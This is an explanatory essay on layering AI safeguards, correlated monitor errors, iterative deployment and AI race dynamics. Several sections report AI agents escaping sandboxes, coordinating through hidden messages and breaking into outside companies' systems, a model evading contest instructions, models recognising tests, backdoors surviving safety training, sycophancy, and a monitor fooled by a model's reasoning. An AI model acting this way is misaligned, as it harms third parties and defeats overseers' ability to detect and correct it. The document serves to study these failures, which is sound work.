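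Many AI developers use one model to check another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how well such checks combine. The test set had 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and a safeguard should block 560 of them. Yang compared language models acting as judges with 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, together they would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%, because the second judge missed about half of the actions that the first missed. The rules alone did slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

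A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud computing, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as misses. Yet the new rules stopped nothing that would have got past the original rules combined with any three of the judges. Working differently from the other safeguards isn't enough either, since a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions, added very little to a group of judges.

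Fixed rules work only on dangers their writers thought of. The miss rate of Yang's rules rose to 52.9% on a set of actions from unfamiliar areas. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Yang also couldn't establish why the judges overlapped so much. The difficulty of the cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method of analysis.

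A judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same basic design, but also for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Ghanem points out that companies tend to train on much the same public data, so changing supplier removes only some of what two models share.

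For a developer choosing a second safeguard, this is a reason to prefer a mediocre check of a different kind from the first over an excellent one of the same kind. Yang's second judge had an overall miss rate of only 10.5%, but it missed half of what the first judge missed. An independent check with a 30% miss rate would have caught more of them.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

In one arrangement, engineers can multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea after one of them helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A second, much simpler system, hardwired with no software, can also shut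 the reactor down.

Littlewood and Rushby ask a different question about each. For the complex system, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that it fails on a given demand. For the simple one, *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. They then show that

P(both fail on a given demand) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

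Both systems can fail together only if the complex one (A) fails and the simple one (B) is imperfect. The proof assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that both fail is then the chance that A fails now and B is imperfect, and these two events are independent once their probabilities are known. A failure of A suggests that the current demand is hard, which would be a reason to worry about how B handles it, but whether B contains a fault at all doesn't depend on which demand arrives.

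That is why the second system has to be very simple. Engineers must be able to examine all of it, and preferably prove it correct, before they can give a believable probability that it has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby think values of *p*<sub>B</sub> between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the engineers must then replace the backup completely.

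A learned classifier, such as a model trained to recognize dangerous requests, fails this requirement. Its developers describe it by the share of cases it misses, so they know it is imperfect. That makes *p*<sub>B</sub> equal to 1, and the bound becomes *p*<sub>A</sub>, the risk with no safeguard. The classifier may still catch most failures, but the developer has to demonstrate that by measuring how often it misses the main system's failures, because it doesn't follow from this theorem.

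*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the condition slightly. It allows a "quasi-perfect" backup, one so unlikely to fail that users would be unlikely to see a failure in its whole lifetime. For a reactor that needs its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, this means a failure probability of roughly 1 in 10,000 per demand. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in 100 fails a hundred times too often to meet that standard, and it may face far more than 100 requests.

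Some safeguards for AI agents might be simple enough for people to believe they are perfect. For example, a short program could refuse every payment to an account that isn't on an approved list, and engineers could check the program line by line. But it wouldn't stop a payment of the wrong amount to an approved supplier. The more kinds of harm a safeguard has to detect, the harder it is to keep it that simple.

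Even an excellent backup doesn't remove the causes that defeat both systems at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding about what the system is for. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for these, which they call *C*:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

If *C* is 1 in 100,000, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1 in 1,000 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both systems to 1 in 10,000 would cut the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a figure below 1 in 100,000 for common causes. Beyond this point, another safeguard, however good, achieves almost nothing, and the developer would do better to look for shared weaknesses. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*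 that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need.

Littlewood and Rushby describe how a shared weakness nearly caused a disaster in 2005. An Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the aircraft had selected as healthier could not send out its commands. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The main system and its safeguard failed together because the designers were wrong about what made a fuel computer healthy.

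The designers may have made the warning computer ignore the device to prevent false alarms, a drawback of every safeguard. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and its monitor wrongly stops one good task in 100, staff will see about ten false alarms for each real failure. They may start approving actions without looking, or switch the monitor off. False alarms also take time to handle, which a developer should subtract from the time it expects to save.

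### Putting up bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic alignment researcher Sam Bowman, makes the most explicit case for preferring several imperfect safeguards to deeper verification of advanced AI. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thinks researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough to predict whether a training run will succeed, at least before AI systems reach the level of human experts. He therefore argues that developers should become very good at noticing when a run has failed.

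Under this plan, researchers would audit each model during training by trying to provoke misbehavior, examining its internal activity and looking for signs of deception in its written reasoning. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Monitoring after release would give them more chances to catch a problem. No single method would be reliable enough, but Bowman expects that about half a dozen good ones would be, because a model would have to evade them all. He argues that this is easier than building a thorough science of alignment, for most levels of confidence that a developer could reach soon.

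This is the product rule with six or seven factors, and Bowman acknowledges its limits. One limit is selection pressure. Each time a developer catches a misaligned model and trains again, another misaligned model gets a chance to pass the audits. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and miss 5% of misaligned ones. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one run in 20 does, the figure is almost 50%. A developer that has retrained many times has reason to fear it is in the second situation.

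Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the audits might repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, while one with only two or three might be unlucky after a handful of attempts. He recommends saving some new checks for late in the process. He also wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether any can get past all the checks, though he accepts that failing to build one that does would be only indirect evidence of safety.

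The other limits matter especially to a company with rivals. Warning signs may be ambiguous, and Bowman says developers should decide how thoroughly to investigate them based partly on whether others are already taking much greater risks. That lets a careless competitor lower the standard. Retraining could also be very slow and expensive, in which case the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. Bowman also expects the plan to become less dependable once models are much better than people at reasoning, because they may get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of.

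Bowman calls the checks "largely-independent", and their combined value depends heavily on whether they are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten protections that each fail one time in ten. All ten will fail together only once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, in which case the last nine protections add nothing.

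Dung and Mai then compare seven methods of alignment against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies now train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three would be vulnerable if:

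- AI abilities went far beyond those of people (for the first method) or improved in a sudden jump (for the other two)
- models learned early in training to pretend to be aligned
- narrow training on something harmful made a model misbehave much more widely
- judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it
- good behavior in training didn't carry over to new situations

Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. A developer that used all three might believe it had three layers of protection when it had little more than one.

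Their comparison is a set of informed judgments, and they call it exploratory. It shows that methods could fail under the same conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. It also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which make up most of Bowman's plan, so it can't refute him directly. An audit of a model's internal activity might well catch something that ratings of its answers missed.

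But the same question applies to the audits. Several of them depend on watching how a model behaves in a test, and GPT-5.2 recognized almost every record of a traditional test as a test, as the previous section described. A model that behaved well whenever it noticed a test could pass all of those audits for the same reason, so they might count as only one check in the multiplication. Examining the model's internal activity would be a better candidate for a second check, because it doesn't rely only on the model's behavior.

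Dung and Mai's analysis suggests where to look for better combinations. One method, debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Another finds and alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. The two share almost no weaknesses apart from the risk that good behavior doesn't carry over to new situations, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Replacing today's AI agents with systems that only explain and predict would avoid still more of the shared weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable for the foreseeable future. They doubt that private companies will accept less capable systems, because of the risk of falling behind.

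## What fast experiments teach, and what they cannot

Bowman's bumpers help only if developers notice when something has gone wrong and can try again. The argument that engineers learn more from quick experiments than from long preparation depends on the same two conditions.

### What a trial is worth

A trial takes time and money, and it may hurt someone. It is worth running if the expected improvement in later decisions outweighs these downsides. Economists call this expected improvement the *value of information*.

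Suppose a company has built an AI agent that has a one in five chance of containing a serious fault. Releasing a sound agent to every customer would bring in $10 million. Releasing a faulty one would do $30 million of damage, including the damage to customers. In millions of dollars, an immediate release is worth on average

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Now suppose the company can first run a pilot with a few customers for $0.5 million. If the agent has the fault, the pilot has a three in four chance of revealing it, but the fault will do $1 million of damage along the way. The company cancels the release if it sees the fault, so the chance that it releases a faulty agent to everyone falls from one in five to one in 20. The plan is worth

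0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 5.8

The information is worth $4.5 million and costs $0.7 million, so the pilot is well worth running unless the fault could do more than $20 million of damage during the pilot.

The pilot is also a waste of $0.7 million if the company will release the agent whatever the result. This may happen when a company feels it must launch next month because of a rival. One way to check is to ask the company beforehand which result would change its plans.

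The same example shows when preparation is worthwhile. Suppose laboratory tests would catch the fault one time in four, independently of whether the pilot would catch it. Running these tests before the pilot saves the company $450,000 on average, so if they cost $500,000, the company should skip them. But if the fault would do $10 million of damage during the pilot, the tests save $900,000 on average and the company should run them. So skipping preparation can make sense when the trial is nearly harmless, but it makes less sense as the trial gets more dangerous.

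### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its version of this argument *iterative deployment*: releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's 2025 statement of principles, contrasts two views of AI progress. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practice for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI took this approach in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees progress as continuous. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

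OpenAI says lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also says it may limit risky systems to trusted users or release only an AI's outputs, not the AI itself.

The economist Joshua Gans makes a related argument with a formal model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If regulators learn which harms matter by watching people use AI, that generally favors faster adoption, because they discover the harms sooner. The case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. In the pilot example, being able to reverse a release helps keep the damage from a fault small.

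Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's statement subtly favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Someone can accept that releases are informative and still share this worry, because how much a company would learn from a release doesn't determine who should have to prove what beforehand.

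OpenAI's best example comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what it did. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results from a machine-learning contest only to an internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post them on a public site, and the model spent an hour finding a way around its *sandbox* (a sealed-off computing environment) to do that. Earlier models had given up when a sandbox blocked them, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed the new behavior.

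OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that examines a whole series of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. This resembles the pilot in the example because the trial was small, somebody was watching, and the result changed the decision.

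OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. The leak was harmless in this case.

### Speed and stability in ordinary software

Programmers who favor fast experiments often point to their own work, where teams release small changes frequently and repair whatever breaks. For years, Google Cloud's DORA surveys of people who build software found that teams who released quickly also tended to have more stable releases, so speed and stability don't have to conflict.

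AI coding tools have complicated that finding. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a June and July 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025), at least nine in ten of whom used AI. AI increases the amount of software that teams deliver but often reduces stability (Harvey, *DORA 2025*, 2025). The previous year's report had also associated AI with slower delivery, so only the stability problem remains. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

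A survey can't show that AI caused the instability, since teams that adopt AI eagerly may differ in other ways, but records of what teams did show a similar pattern. CircleCI (2026), which sells tools for testing and releasing software, analyzed about 28 million automated runs from more than 22,000 organizations in September 2025. The average number of daily runs had risen 59% in a year. It had nearly doubled for the busiest 5% of teams but risen only 4% for the median team.

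Much of the extra activity never reached users. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the analysis, notes that the median team did 15% more work on drafts of new features and 7% less on the main version of its software. Only 70.8% of runs on main versions succeeded, the lowest share in five years and well below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. Both companies sell help with this problem, so their claims call for some caution. A failed run also often means that an automatic check stopped a bad change before it reached users.

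These figures suggest that teams can go faster safely if their capacity to check and repair grows as quickly, and that many teams' capacity hasn't. Yet the average team in the data still recovered from a failed run in 72 minutes, a recovery time that few other kinds of engineering allow.

### When a failure can teach

Software teams can rely on learning from failure because their failures usually meet three conditions. A failure must be *visible*, so that somebody notices and understands it. It must be *recoverable*, so that people can undo the damage without unacceptable losses. It must also be *representative* of later use, so that the lesson still applies when the system has more users or becomes more capable. In the pilot example, visibility is the three in four chance of seeing the fault, recoverability keeps the damage to $1 million, and representativeness is assumed.

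OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 came fairly close to meeting all three. The company finished releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

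The failure was representative because it happened to real users doing what they normally did. OpenAI learned from it that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release.

But OpenAI could have learned most of this before the launch. Some of its expert testers had already said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, and it gave their approval more weight than the testers' doubts. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to find out whether the model is too eager to please them. OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped cause the problem, so both the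 training and the trial relied on user approval. A few thousand volunteers who knew what to look for might have exposed the problem, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would sometimes add a trial phase with volunteers.

The quick return to the old model was also not a complete recovery. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company can restore an old model in a day, but that doesn't reverse what users have already done with the new one's encouragement, such as sending a resignation letter.

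### Agents that left their tests

The incidents of 2026 meet the conditions much less well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's own models had broken into the systems of three organizations during similar tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

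People saw early signs of the OpenAI incident but didn't understand them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in mid-May. Later that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't realize what the messages meant. Staff closed one security hole, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. Within days the agents were exchanging messages again, and they later broke into Hugging Face.

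OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20. The same day, it published its account of how well limited, monitored use of the long-running model had worked.

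Anthropic's incidents went undetected for longer. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found incidents dating back to April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, so it had gone about seven months without learning from that failure.

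Developers can also see a failure without understanding it. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational mistakes than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It revised this view in a later assessment, for which researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behavior didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup. One of its newer kinds of monitor would still have missed this incident, because it accepted the model's written explanation that nothing was real.

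One of Anthropic's models got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that was public for roughly an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The affected organizations had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and their recovery was only partial because they can replace stolen passwords but can't make copied data private again.

It is harder to say whether the failures were representative. A Harvard economist writing in Business Standard concedes that experts could fairly call OpenAI's test unrepresentative, because the company had weakened the safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it has the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way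 in ordinary use, where nobody is telling them to carry out a cyberattack.

OpenAI's incident happened partly because agents kept going when a problem seemed impossible. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. The long-running model that got around its sandbox was working on a machine-learning contest, with no instruction to hack anything.

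Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation to test how its newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

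This somewhat supports the argument for experiments. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehavior this severe in its checks before release, and its testers had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether it was real. News of one failure also helped uncover others. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and on July 29 Irregular, the firm that had built the faulty environment for Anthropic, told OpenAI about a similar mistake in a test of OpenAI's models.

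But the companies could have run the same experiments without endangering anyone else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to let a model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The companies would have learned much the same from an escape into a second sealed environment, and rushing the tests saved them only a little preparation.

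### Systems that must work the first time

In the post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that learning from failure will eventually stop being an option. He was once a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built part of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't make a practice trip to the sun, but they could test it against heat, vibration and radiation on Earth, and it worked the first time.

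Byrnes explains that engineers manage this by knowing exactly what the device should do and which conditions it will meet. They also have a detailed theory of how it works, which predicts that it will succeed. Each test produces many measurements that they compare with the theory. A mismatch means they have misunderstood something, even if the device passed.

He then imagines an AGI that founds and runs companies by itself, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a complete specification in 1994, since cloud computing businesses of the modern kind didn't exist until his company and others invented them. For the same reason, nobody can specify what such an AGI should do each day. Yet AGIs will have to behave well the first time they are spreading around the world and could make their power permanent, because people may not get a second try. So he considers the methods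 of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for AGI, but admits that nobody, including him, currently knows how to apply them.

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written in 2021 that adopting the best safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. Achiam suggested writing hundreds of pages of specifications. Byrnes thinks a long list of prohibitions doesn't help, because an AGI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, and for one that obeys their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work just as well. He argues that engineers don't understand enough to guarantee either kind of compliance.

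He also considers the reply that AI will improve gradually, so developers can test each small step. He compares this with the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, doesn't show that the full-sized bomb is safe. This directly challenges OpenAI's continuous view, because smooth progress can still cross a threshold. Developers can learn a great deal from gradual release if they have a theory that connects small trials to large ones. Otherwise they learn mainly that nothing has gone wrong so far.

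One commenter suggested that AI developers aim for 99.99% success on narrow tasks, just as car makers don't have to solve every problem that traffic causes. In reply, Byrnes distinguished reliability from robustness. A *reliable* system does a particular thing well in a particular situation, while a *robust* one continues to work when the situation changes. A car might succeed 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain. He believes developers could make language models 99.99% reliable, but the models sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations, and nobody has yet built one that users can't trick into breaking its rules. The trials behind the 3/*p* rule measure only reliability.

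Other replies accept much of this and look for ways around it. One suggests specifying only the outcomes to avoid and the states in which they could happen. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who worked on the experiment with 27 programs, developed this method for industrial accidents. Another reply recommends focusing on controls that engineers already understand, such as a switch that cuts the power to a data center. Such a switch could be simple enough to trust, but somebody would still have to know when to use it, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

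A third commenter points out that developers will run a whole data center of AIs. If 99.9% of them behave well, those AIs can keep the rest in check, much as people build reliable institutions out of unreliable individuals. The July incident provides a little evidence for and against this. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. But one agent had doubts about attacking a real system and dropped them after another agent posted a go-ahead, and the refusals didn't prevent the break-in. Copies of one model are also likely to share weaknesses.

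A commenter who broadly agrees with Byrnes explains why many people at AI companies aren't convinced. Much of their safety work on current systems is writing long specifications of how a model should behave, which get longer as models become more capable. People who see this working tend to distrust abstract arguments that the future will be different.

Byrnes's argument applies to systems that could do something irreversible on a large scale. For those systems, it removes the main reason to prefer a trial to preparation. It doesn't count against quick experiments with a file-tidying agent that has good backups.

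### Could safety measures make the first disaster worse?

Three philosophers have made an argument that seems to point the other way. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so giving it to her is a mistake. They suggest that AI safety measures may work like the chalk, in four steps:

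1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If the argument is sound, people shouldn't provide safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and asks readers which premise they would give up. The argument covers only measures that let a system become more dangerous, so it doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments. The paper defines "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The sycophantic update and the 2026 break-ins were nowhere near that, and the argument gives no reason to want more small incidents for the sake of their lessons.

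The most obvious objection is that good safety measures might prevent the disaster altogether. But if a disaster now would kill 10,000 people, and a safeguard postpones it until AI could kill a million, the safeguard reduces the expected number of deaths only if it also cuts the chance of the disaster to below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than random damage, because it needs very precise control and random damage needs none. Using AI to improve safety may keep it in balance with the danger on average, but a brief lapse could still be disastrous.

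Their doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that failure is certain. Without that premise, the answer depends on numbers that nobody has estimated well. The paper mentions this reply but leaves it for later work.

Another objection is that the first disaster may not be the last. The authors discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If he will attack the town and the city regardless, it is obviously right to save the village, even though this makes his first attack a bigger one. They answer that the later disasters may not be certain, and that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. But if an early AI disaster helps only because people respond with more safety measures, then by the original argument those measures will make the next disaster worse. An early failure improves matters if it persuades people to stop building more powerful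 AI, or at least to build it more slowly. The argument therefore supports limits on building powerful AI more than it supports carelessness in building it, and the authors list a ban on some kinds of AI research among its possible consequences.

Some safety measures are like chalk, which helps a climber get higher before she falls, but others are more like handles fixed to the rock. In the paper's analogy, handles could be a great idea, because the climber can grab them as she falls. Backups, spending limits and sealed test environments are like handles because they reduce the harm of a failure whenever it comes. A monitor may be more like chalk if it leads a company to release a stronger model than it would otherwise have dared to. So whether a safeguard makes the eventual failure worse depends partly on how the developer responds to the added confidence.

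A company that skips safety work to stay ahead of a rival can't rely on this argument. It may fail earlier because it has fewer safeguards, but it is also building more powerful systems sooner, so its first failure won't necessarily be smaller.

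## How rivalry lowers the safety a developer chooses

A company that hurries to stay ahead of a rival gives the rival a reason to hurry too. Several economists and AI researchers have modeled the consequences. Their models bear on two premises from the first section: that saving time raises the developer's chance of arriving first, and that doing so adds less risk than it avoids.

### A race between two companies

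In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

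Each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal probability, from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when μ is low, almost any team can win by being reckless.

Suppose two companies race with μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues think this uncertainty is close to the real situation, since developers know what resources they have but not how hard advanced AI will be to build. If both companies take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning and the AI is certain to be safe.

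If one company now lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of arriving first rises to 56.4%, and its chance of arriving first with a safe system rises from 50% to 50.8%. But by the formula from the first section, the chance that the AI is safe, whoever builds it, falls from 100% to 94.4%, so the company exposes everyone to a 5.6% risk of disaster for a small gain.

The rival's chance of success has meanwhile dropped to 43.6%, so it has a reason to cut its own safety. To find where this stops, suppose all *n* teams have the same safety *s* and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it was already going to win one time in *n*, and those wins are now less safe by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

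*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

With two companies, *s* is 1.5/2, or 0.75. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. Each company is as likely to win as at the start, but the AI now has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, so each company's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 37.5%.

The first company was right that saving time would raise its chance of winning, but only until its rival cut corners too. After that, neither company had gained a lead, and each could truthfully complain that the other was being careless.

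The model leaves out some things that matter to the argument for cutting corners. Its teams are all equally hostile and follow the same rule for choosing safety, so none of them is the unusually careful developer the argument is about. Every gain in safety also reduces speed in the model, which rules out quick substitutions such as the backups for the file-tidying agent.

### More teams and more information

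In this version of the model, the teams take full precautions if μ is at least *e* × *n*. Two companies with an enmity of 1 would therefore be perfectly safe if μ were 2. If μ were only 0.75, they would choose a safety level of 0.375, and the risk of disaster would be 62.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 1.5:

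| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability, because then only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

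The effect of information is more surprising. The race is safest when the teams are completely ignorant. Once they know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a safety just below 0.2, and would do so because it prefers some chance of success to losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, at which point the second team would have to cut its safety to zero to win. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety of 0.6. In this model, a longer lead makes the winner safer, and a very close race is extremely dangerous.

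This doesn't make secrecy safer in general, because when μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team to know everyone's capability than to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

They suggest lowering enmity by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies their model to another idea, a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing less painful, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies regard money spent on good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.625. For the two companies in the table, with everyone's capability known, the risk drops from 52% to about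 36%. However, a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

### Capable laggards

In the model with full information, teams are most reckless when they are evenly matched. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this can reverse when states are able to delay using a dangerous technology until they have learned how to reduce its risks.

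If the trailing state has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so the shared danger grows as the gap closes. But a state that hates its rival and is only moderately far behind may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand. If it caught up, it could compete more safely, so closing the gap would reduce the danger.

A developer therefore can't assume that lengthening its lead will make everyone safer. A longer lead gives it more time for safety work, but may also make a patient rival desperate. Which effect is larger depends on how bad the rival thinks losing would be, which the developer may know very little about.

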